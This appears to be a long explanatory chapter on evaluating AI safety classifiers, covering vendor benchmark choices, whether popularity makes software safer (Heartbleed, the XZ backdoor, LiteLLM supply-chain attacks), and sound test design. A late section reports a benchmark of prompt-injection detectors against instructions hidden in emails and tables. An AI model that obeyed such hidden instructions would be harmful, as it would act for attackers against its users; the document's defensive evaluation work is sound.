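The claim about sharing code is the easiest to support. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines require code for reusable tools, and new datasets must normally be available to reviewers without a personal request to the authors. Requirements are looser for other work, and analytical papers can omit code with a justification. All authors fill in a checklist on topics such as reproducibility, but NeurIPS told reviewers in 2025 that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Shared code makes an outside test easier, but someone still has to run it. Developers can also share their materials without a conference's encouragement, as the Qwen team did when it published one of its test sets for Qwen3Guard.

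### Guard models and the maker's name

Developers released many widely used safety classifiers without first publishing papers on them at a prestigious venue. Alibaba and OpenAI described Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in their own technical reports. Meta, Google and IBM first released their papers on Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian as preprints, which don't require peer review. Falconsai's image filter has a model card instead of a paper. At least one classifier, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, later passed peer review at NeurIPS in 2024.

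When a tool's results haven't appeared at a venue, developers may treat its maker's name as a sign of quality. A well-known company can afford careful testing and has a reputation to protect. But it also chooses how to present its results, and no outside reviewer can require changes before publication.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows what such a reviewer might have changed. It gives the eight-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of every rival. As the first section explained, the team used whichever treatment of "controversial" items scored higher on each set. The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

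| Guard model and setting | Average F1 on English prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, best setting for each set | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" always counts as safe | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" always counts as unsafe | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 |

If either setting is fixed in advance, Qwen3Guard falls to second place behind PolyGuard, a guard unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark of almost the same name. The team disclosed its method in a note under the table. A reviewer could have asked for the fixed-setting averages without running any code, but the NeurIPS experiments give little reason to think every committee would have.

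A company's reputation also gives it a reason to maintain quality only if users notice when a product fails, and they seldom notice what a guard model misses. Even a deserved reputation may not apply to the next release. For example, Llama Guard 4 scored much lower than Llama Guard 2 on EU privacy law. Peer review has the same limit, because reviewers assess the version in the paper and the maker can replace it the following month.

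## Does popularity make software more secure?

Popularity may be a sign that a tool is already good. Many software developers make the stronger claim that popularity improves a tool. A widely used program has more people to notice its faults, more volunteers to repair them and more companies with a reason to pay for the work. If the same were true of safety classifiers, a developer could sensibly choose the popular one even if it started out no better than its rivals.

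### The "many eyes" argument

Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open-source software, wrote the best-known version of this argument in the late 1990s. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he tries to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers developed over the internet, worked so well. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released more than one version a day and relied on users to find the faults. Raymond concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which became known as Linus's Law. Each user runs the program a little differently, so new users find faults that earlier ones missed. Because the code is public, one person can find a fault and another can work out how to fix it.

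Probability gives the argument some support. If each of n users independently has a probability p of noticing and reporting a fault within a year, then:

chance that someone reports it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a flaw, a program with 100 users has a 9.5% chance of a report, and one with 5,000 users has a 99.3% chance. But more users don't help if each user's chance is zero. That chance may also shrink as a program becomes popular if users leave the checking to others, as the developers interviewed about security libraries seemed to do.

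Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law is that Linux would otherwise have collapsed under its own bugs, but one successful project is weak support for a general law. *Increased security through open source* (2008) cites evidence that patches come out almost twice as fast for open-source software as for closed software. That is a reason to prefer open code, but it doesn't help a developer choose between a popular open tool and an obscure one.

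There is also evidence against the law. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites a study in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) as files changed by fewer. This doesn't refute Raymond either, because people who change a file are not necessarily checking it, and the files that many people change may be the largest and most complicated.

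### Heartbleed and XZ

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts web traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on 7 April 2014, let outsiders read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it exposed 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites. The flaw had been in the code since 2011, but hardly anyone had been checking the code for flaws. Walden reports that the project had no full-time developers and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation counted one full-time developer, according to Communications of the ACM, and put donations at about $2,000 a year. Engineers at the security company Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google eventually found the flaw, and ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) describes the repair as surprisingly fast.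 Linus's Law therefore held for fixing the flaw but not for finding it. Marquess still considered the law valid, but stressed the word "enough" in its condition, "given enough eyeballs".

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, announced on a public mailing list that the two latest versions contained a backdoor, hidden code that could have given an attacker control of many servers. For years the project had depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. The second person with authority to publish releases, who used the name Jia Tan, had planted the backdoor. Freund found it by accident while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. The bad versions had been out for about five weeks and had mostly reached test editions of Linux.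 Because the code was open, Freund could trace the delay to its source, but the project had no independent reviewer despite its millions of users.

Both programs were on a huge number of machines mainly because other software included them. Many downloads on model hubs probably have the same cause, and they don't add people who check the code either.

### Why counts of known vulnerabilities mislead

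Studies of whether popular software is more secure usually measure security by the number of known vulnerabilities. That number can rise even as a project improves, as it did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Walden counted 66 reported vulnerabilities before Heartbleed and 110 between Heartbleed and the end of 2019. Reporting began only in 2002, so the rate rose from about five a year to about 19. But Heartbleed had also brought in money for four full-time developers and a code audit, and by the end of 2016 the code was simpler and the team was making three times as many changes a month. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security.

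The count depends on two things:

known vulnerabilities = vulnerabilities in the code × share that people have found

An invented example with three libraries shows how this can mislead in either direction.

| Library | Vulnerabilities in the code | Share found | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and closely examined | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Obscure | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Popular but neglected | 200 | 2% | 4 |

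The safest library appears to be the most dangerous, and vice versa. If most popular libraries were like the first, a study would find that popular libraries have more vulnerabilities than obscure ones, when they actually have fewer. If most were like the third, as OpenSSL was before 2014, popular libraries would look slightly safer than obscure ones in the study, when they are actually twice as bad.

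### Security practices and the OpenSSF Scorecard

Some researchers have tried to predict vulnerabilities from how a project is run. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released a free tool for this called Scorecard in November 2020. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) describes it as 18 measures, each scored from 0 to 10. They include whether someone reviews changes before they enter the code and whether the project is still active. Scorecard combines the measures into an overall score. *DCI* (2026) points out that Scorecard also measures popularity to some extent, for example by rewarding projects with many contributors, although that is not its purpose.

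*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared overall scores with reported vulnerabilities for 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The team suggests popularity as a possible reason, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads a year and heavy use brings more testing and more attacks. But they didn't control for popularity, and the score explained only about 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts. The data also left out packages with no reported vulnerabilities, so any well-run packages among them could not count in favour of high scores.

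Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the comparison with 146,951 JavaScript repositories and got the opposite result. This time they counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in a project's dependencies. They also matched projects by downloads, age, size, and number of contributors and dependencies. Projects with above-average scores had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar projects with lower scores. The overall mean was 16.4.

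Zahan and Williams attribute the new result to the larger dataset and better controls, but the change in what they counted probably matters too. A vulnerability that a careful project finds and fixes counts against it in the 2022 study but not in the 2025 one. Part of the new result may also be circular, because one of the 18 measures in the overall score is the number of unfixed vulnerabilities. Code review, taken alone, was associated with more unfixed vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suspect that reviewers find more of them, which would be the same problem as with OpenSSL.

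### Do popular projects fix flaws faster?

Speed of repair seems a fairer test, because it doesn't penalise a project for finding its own faults. In *Chasing the Clock*, Rabbi, Champa and colleagues (2025) examined 1,411 libraries with known vulnerabilities on Maven, the main source of Java packages. They measured a library's popularity by how many other package versions depended on it. More popular libraries were slightly slower to fix vulnerabilities, but the rank correlation between popularity and time to fix was only 0.13. With a correlation that weak, the more popular of two libraries would be the slower one only about 54% of the time. The paper concludes that popular libraries were faster, but its statistics and charts show the reverse.

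Even this small difference is hard to interpret. Rabbi and colleagues counted from a library's first release with the flaw, so their averages of roughly 1,400 to 1,700 days include years when nobody knew about it. A popular project whose users found a ten-year-old flaw would look very slow, even if it released a fix the next day. The team also removed 210 statistical outliers, which probably included many of the most popular libraries.

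Measuring the time to fix a flaw from its public disclosure doesn't solve the problem. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found cases where the fixed version came out before the listed disclosure date, which would make the time to fix negative.

Zahan and Williams measured how long packages kept using a dependency after a fixed version was available, though they had data for only 15% of their packages. According to their abstract, packages with more downloads updated faster, but the analysis behind this claim doesn't show that they were faster overall. It compares high and low Scorecard scores among packages with many downloads, where high scores went with faster updates. Among packages with few downloads, high scores went with slower updates.

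How often a project releases new versions seems to be a better guide to its security than its popularity. In the Maven data, libraries with more frequent releases fixed vulnerabilities sooner, with a correlation of -0.25. This correlation is also weak, but it is about twice as strong as the one with popularity, and developers can see a project's release dates for free.

### Stars and weaknesses in AI tool servers

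A census from September 2026 searches code directly instead of relying on reported vulnerabilities. It covers software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to let language models use outside tools such as files, databases and calendars. An MCP server is a program that provides these tools, often with access to the user's files and passwords. Anyone can list a server in the public registry.

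Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the registry and scanned the 14,353 whose code was available. The scanner looked for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as accepting connections without a password. It found at least one pattern in 15.2% of servers and a high-severity pattern in 11.1%.

The rank correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The most starred tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest, with 7.5% having high-severity findings. Kraishan also reports that this share peaked at 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth. Popularity can't explain the peak, because about half of all servers had no stars, so the lowest tenths contain only servers with zero stars. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest tenth had enough visibility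 to attract users but not reviewers.

Popularity looked more useful once Kraishan controlled for the amount of code, the project's age and a few other features. A server with ten stars had about 45% lower odds of a high-severity finding than a similar server with no stars, and one with 1,000 stars had about 82% lower odds. Few servers have that many stars, and the median server has one. The simple correlation doesn't show this effect because popular servers tend to be larger, and more code gives the scanner more chances to find something.

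The correlation of zero is the better guide when choosing among all servers, because a user who installs a popular server also gets its additional code. The adjusted figures are more useful for comparing two servers of similar size and age. Neither result shows that stars make a server safer, since careful programmers may attract more stars.

The scanner was often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 165 of them real, a precision of 56%. Precision ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for one type of injection flaw. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Only one person labelled the findings, and the scanner read at most 40 files from each project. The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to hide a sizeable correlation. But false alarms could hide a real benefit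 of popularity if they were more common in large, popular servers.

Changes over time were a stronger warning sign than a lack of stars. Servers that had kept their names and identifiers but changed their description or the address they connect to had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. At least 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, probably for ordinary reasons in most cases. The stars that lead users to trust a server may therefore have been given to an earlier version of it.

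### Trivy and LiteLLM

Popularity can also increase the damage when something goes wrong. Most products depend on a long software supply chain of outside packages, models and services, and an attacker who gets into one popular package can reach everyone who installs it.

LiteLLM is a free library and gateway that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) links this to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a popular tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy when preparing releases, which exposed the library to attack.

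Estimates of the damage vary widely:

| Source | Estimate | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | More than 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Daniel Hnyk, using PyPI's public data | 46,996 downloads | 46 minutes |
| CloudSEK, a security company | 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build systems | 40 minutes |

Hnyk's count comes from Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), and CloudSEK's comes from SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because PyPI runs the service and removed the packages itself. CloudSEK's estimate of build systems is more than three times PyPI's download count, and the company says its figures need independent checks. Some downloads are also repeats, so the download count doesn't equal the number of victims.

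In one respect the many eyes worked. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports after 79 minutes and blocked the malicious versions a little over an hour later. But LiteLLM's popularity meant that even this delay was costly:

bad downloads = downloads of the newest version per minute × minutes until removal

A compromised package with a hundredth of LiteLLM's traffic would have had to stay online for more than ten days to cause as many bad downloads. Popularity would reduce the total damage only if people noticed attacks faster in proportion to a package's number of users. That seems unlikely for packages as popular as LiteLLM.

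An individual developer's risk depends on how likely attackers are to choose a package and how quickly someone notices, not on how many other people are affected. Popularity probably increases both the likelihood of an attack and the speed of detection, and these incidents aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. Datadog Security Labs dates the same group's attack on Telnyx, a package for telephone services, to 27 March. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to block the malicious versions, over an hour longer than for LiteLLM, but two packages are too few to draw a conclusion.

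LiteLLM's developers adopted a safer way of publishing after the March attack, but the extra attention didn't prevent another. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) confirms that the project published a compromised version on 21 October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that malicious copies were available through PyPI and Docker, a service for packaged software.

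PyPI advises developers to wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions in March, although it can delay urgent fixes. Waiting works only if other people install the release first and notice what is wrong with it.

### A missed message leaves no error

Waiting helps much less with a safety classifier, because early users may never notice its worst faults. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people discovered the malicious version of LiteLLM in March because a mistake in the malware crashed a machine. Freund found the XZ backdoor because logins were slow. Heartbleed had no such symptom and went unnoticed for more than two years.

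A classifier's misses are more like Heartbleed. When a guard model misses a harmful message, it returns "safe", as it does for a harmless one, and the product keeps running normally. In Raymond's chapter, Torvalds calls finding a bug a bigger challenge than understanding it, and a missed message is especially hard to find. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance of noticing and reporting a certain kind of miss, there would be only a 0.5% chance that any of 5,000 users would do so.

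The people who see a miss may also not want to report it. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a crime is unlikely to complain, while someone whose innocent question is refused might. In a million prompts, the self-harm classifier in the first section's example would miss 40 and wrongly flag 9,996. If 1% of the wrongly flagged users complained, the developer would receive about 100 complaints about false alarms and perhaps none about misses. The obvious response would be to raise the threshold, which would reduce the complaints but make the classifier miss more. Complaints from wide use could therefore lead a developer to make a guard less annoying but also less safe.

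Guard models are also harder to repair than ordinary code, where a programmer can often correct a few lines and check that the flaw has gone. A guard model has no faulty line to correct, and retraining it to catch one kind of message can change its answers to others. Developers may also disagree about whether there is a fault, because their policies differ.

Some researchers do look for what these tools miss. GuardBench, Harsh and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all tested a version of Llama Guard, so its weaknesses are fairly well known. But they tested it because it interested researchers, not because it was widely used. Falconsai's image filter has had far more downloads than most guard models and much less outside testing.

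Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that having many people inspect software improved computer security because the field learned to invite scrutiny, act on reports and publish what people found. They see AI as further behind, with terms of service that discourage testing and few clear ways to report a fault. Open classifiers avoid the restrictions on testing, but there are still few clear ways to report their faults. OpenSSL publishes a numbered list of its vulnerabilities, so users can check whether a flaw affects them, but developers have no comparable list of the messages that guard models miss. A hundred companies could each find the same gap in a popular guard model and privately add a rule to block it, and the next company to install the model would still have the gap.

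## What would a sound test of a safety classifier involve?

A guard's misses produce no error message and few complaints, so someone has to look for them. Hospitals faced the same problem with a tool that predicts sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, supplied the tool, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

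### The Epic sepsis model

The Michigan team scored Epic's sepsis model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the team measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

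TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* says that Epic's sepsis model identifies 63% of at-risk patients. That mistakes the model's AUC for its recall, which was far lower. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Epic replied that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might overlook, and that it would probably have found 183 of them in this study, or about 7% of the patients with sepsis. The company also said that the team had chosen a low threshold that flags many patients and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. The objection about tuning is stronger, since the study didn't test a tuned model.

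Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, didn't call Epic's own analysis wrong. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model had largely learned to detect that doctors were already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes another evaluation, in which the model's score fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

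Michigan's poor result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the model and found an AUC of 65%. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside AUCs ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

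Epic released a second version in 2022. Epic had started work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the published criticism can't have prompted it. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, in line with the 83% to 86% that Epic had reported. The old version scored 65% to 84% in the same comparison. For each health system, the team also found the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

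| Health system | Threshold for 60% recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. A good AUC at four large health systems doesn't show where a fifth should set its threshold. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

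### The steps of a test

An adopter can avoid most of these problems by making the important decisions before seeing any results.

1. **Write down the policy.** It should say what the product must block and what it must allow, with examples close to the line. Epic's two definitions of sepsis show how much depends on this step.
2. **Sample real traffic.** Every message needs a known chance of selection, including those that an existing filter blocks. User reports are no substitute for this sample.
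3. **Have at least three people label each message.** They should work separately, without seeing the guard's verdict, and the majority decides.
4. **Fix the settings.** These include the guard's version, its threshold, the treatment of any "controversial" label and the way to count messages it fails to process. An adopter can choose them on an earlier batch of messages, but not on the test sample.
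5. **Run the guard without acting on its verdicts.** Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested Epic's second version this way. The model scored patients every 15 minutes, and clinicians never saw the scores.
6. **Report recall and the false positive rate, each with an interval.** The report should break both down by language and by category of harm.
7. **Repeat the test on a schedule**, and after any change to the guard, the policy or the users.

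The fourth step includes failures because leaving them out can make a tool look better than it is. The 2026 study excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients became septic within an hour, before a needed blood count was available. Counting these cases as misses would lower the model's recall there from 60% to about 42%. A guard can similarly fail on messages that are too long or in a format it can't read.

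Adopters also need to decide whether to measure accuracy for each prediction or for a whole hospital visit or conversation. At Emory, the second version's AUC was 90% when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, but 76% when they counted every prediction. Similarly, a chatbot guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations, if its errors are independent.

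The last step guards against distribution shift. When the pandemic began, hospitals were using the same sepsis model on a changed patient population. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that sepsis alerts jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

### Why one labeller is not enough

When harm is rare, a small labelling error can badly distort a test's results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and a classifier catches 80 of them. A labeller correctly marks all 100 as harmful but also mislabels 1% of the harmless messages, which adds 99 to the harmful set. The classifier correctly passed nearly all of those 99, but the test counts them as misses, so its measured recall drops from 80% to about 41%.

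If three such people labelled each message and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would mislabel only about three harmless messages as harmful, and measured recall would be 78%. Real labellers tend to get the same borderline messages wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the apparent violations will be false. Pinterest uses a language model as the labeller. Before relying on it for a policy, the team checks its labels against the majority vote of three people, and keeps checking afterwards. This costs less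 than a tenth as much as human review alone.

An adopter could do the same for a guard, with the extra precaution of using a labelling model from a different family. Two models from the same family may miss the same harmful messages, which would make the guard's recall look better than it is.

### How many messages does a test need?

The number of harmful items in the sample determines how precisely a test can measure recall. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, written for medical tests, gives the standard formula. For a 95% interval, it is:

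harmful items needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

If recall is near 80% and the adopter wants it to within 5 percentage points, the answer is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 harmful items. To find that many in a random sample, divide by prevalence:

| Prevalence | Messages to label, within 10 points | Messages to label, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 615 | 2,460 |
| 1% | 6,150 | 24,600 |
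| 0.04% (self-harm prompts at OpenAI) | 154,000 | 615,000 |

At three messages a minute, one person would need about 137 hours to label 24,600 messages. If three people each labeled every message, they would need 410 hours in total. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the labeling time.

The figure of 246 is close to a minimum. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 264 positive cases for the same recall and margin. If recall turned out to be lower than expected, at 50%, the adopter would need 384 harmful items.

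The false positive rate is much easier to measure, because harmless messages are plentiful. The same 24,600 messages would be enough to estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.12 percentage points. A small test can therefore show clearly that a guard annoys users by flagging harmless messages, but it provides little information about how many harmful messages the guard misses.

Breaking results down by language and category requires a much larger test set, since each group needs its own 246 harmful items. A product with five languages and six categories has 30 groups, so it would need 7,380 items. Few adopters can collect that many, but they can still publish the interval for each group so that readers don't mistake a rough estimate for a firm result. With 20 harmful items in Portuguese and a measured recall of 80%, for example, the margin is about 18 points either way.

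### Stratified sampling

Most of the messages people label in a random sample are obviously harmless. Stratified sampling reduces this wasted work. The adopter gives every message a rough risk score using any classifier that takes little compute, sorts the messages into bands by score, and labels a larger share of the messages in the riskier bands. People still judge whether each sampled message is harmful, and the score affects only which messages they label.

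The adopter must then undo the imbalance by weighting each message by the number of messages it stands for. Here is an invented example with a million messages:

| Risk score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Caught by the guard | Weight | Estimated harmful | Estimated caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 352 | 20 | 8,000 | 7,040 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 23 | 40 | 1,800 | 920 |
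| Low | 900,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 446 | 375 | | 10,100 | 7,960 |

Recall is 79% with weights (7,960 out of 10,100), but would be 84% without them (375 out of 446). The unweighted figure is too high because the sample contains too many blatant messages, which the guard catches easily. The false positive rate needs the same weighting.

These 6,000 labels measure recall to within about 6 points, while a random sample would need about 17,500 labels to do the same. But the result depends heavily on the one harmful message in the low band. If the sample had contained two such misses, estimated recall would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 81%. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the underlying formula, in which a band's contribution to the uncertainty grows with the square of its share of the traffic.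 It is therefore a mistake to skip the low band because it seems empty, especially since the guard's most surprising misses are probably there.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend that online platforms use stratified sampling to measure the accuracy of their automated moderation, which EU law requires them to report. In their simulations it measured recall efficiently, and they also applied it to part of Reddit. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) quantifies the benefit for a different task, finding paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. The team drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. If those are standard deviations, random sampling would need almost six times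 as many labels to achieve the same spread.

Pinterest's version gives each item its own chance of selection instead of grouping items into bands. The chance depends on the item's risk score and number of views, and the team weights each sampled item by its inverse. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. Without it, violations that the model scored as harmless could never enter the sample, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

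### Does a benchmark measure the harm it names?

An adopter who can't run a large test may fall back on a public benchmark. Its score is useful only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. A benchmark called "harassment" might contain mostly swearing, and a classifier could do well on it without recognising a politely worded threat.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most (78%) came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The paper gives "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed meaning. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate,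 because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so the figures for safety classifiers alone could be better or worse.

Sepsis shows how much a definition can change a result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report on the silent test at Mass General Brigham. They scored one set of predictions, for 198,494 hospital visits, against three established definitions:

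| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Patients who met it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 94% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 89% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 85% |

All three definitions are respectable, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of these AUCs. Definitions of hate speech or self-harm vary at least as much and are less standardised.

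Adopters can check a benchmark's construct validity in an afternoon. The person responsible for the product's policy relabels 100 of the benchmark's items without seeing the original labels. If 20 of the new labels differ from the originals, a guard that followed the product's policy perfectly would score only about 80% on that benchmark. A higher score would suggest that the guard follows someone else's policy.

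Bean and colleagues also advise benchmark makers to keep unrelated skills out of the score. More than a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, which some models have difficulty producing. If a guard detects a threat but gives its verdict in the wrong format, that is a software problem the adopter may be able to fix with a few lines of code.

### Withholding a whole source

Even a benchmark that defines harm well can overstate a classifier's ability if the classifier has seen similar data. When developers pool datasets and split them at random, examples from every dataset appear in both the training data and the test. If all the harmless examples are office emails and all the attacks come from a hacking game, a classifier can score well by telling emails from game text, without learning to recognize attacks.

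Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage. The maker trains the classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared leave-one-dataset-out testing with ordinary random splits for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. Fomin built simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and did so on four language models. AUC was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points lower with leave-one-dataset-out testing than with random splits.

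Even the smaller gaps are large compared with the errors that ordinary testing suggested. On one of the language models, AUC fell from 99.6% to 91.2%, so the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranked a malicious one rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The gap varied widely between datasets. For the six with official test sets, accuracy on the withheld dataset was 1 to 25 points lower, so a maker can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every future score. The gap may also be larger or smaller for full-sized guard models than for Fomin's simple classifiers.

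Most adopters can't run this test because it requires retraining the guard many times. Makers can run it, and could report the result for each withheld dataset beside the usual average in the model card. Adopters can get a similar check by testing the guard on their own private messages, which its maker can't have trained on.

### What an adopter can do in a week

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is free software that runs many open guards through one interface and converts their verdicts to a common format, so a developer can compare several guards without writing separate code for each.

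Mozilla.ai's own comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, shows why this is worth doing. It tested ten detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks hidden in emails but only 2% of those hidden in tables. Another, PIGuard, caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables. A developer whose product reads spreadsheets would have learned nothing useful from Sentinel's result on emails. The test's harmless examples were chatbot prompts rather than ordinary emails and tables, so it can't show how often either detector would flag a harmless spreadsheet.

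The team also ran a general-purpose judge, FlowJudge, three times on the same data. Its F1 was 0.5 every time, but agreement between runs on individual items was only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An adopter should run each guard at least twice on the same messages before trusting a single verdict.

The software's documentation includes some ready-made scores, but they don't replace a local test. *Qwen3Guard* lists an F1 of 0.97 on one public dataset and a false positive rate of 81% on another. The contamination column is blank, so an adopter can't tell whether the guard was trained on the data behind its best score.

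Two people could compare two guards on their own traffic in a week. They would spend Monday writing the policy and collecting 50,000 recent messages, with personal details removed. On Tuesday they would fix the settings and run both guards on everything. They would label messages on Wednesday and Thursday and write the report on Friday. At three messages a minute, each could label about 2,100 in two six-hour days, enough for both to label the same set and discuss their disagreements.

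The best use of those labels is to start with the messages on which the guards disagree. Messages that both flag or both pass can't change which guard catches more. Suppose the guards disagree on 900 messages, and labelling them gives this result:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only guard A flagged it | 110 | 300 |
| Only guard B flagged it | 40 | 450 |

Guard A caught 70 more harmful messages than guard B and raised 150 fewer false alarms. Labeling the other 49,100 messages could not reverse that result. Guard A is therefore the clear winner for this traffic at these settings, even though neither guard's recall is known.

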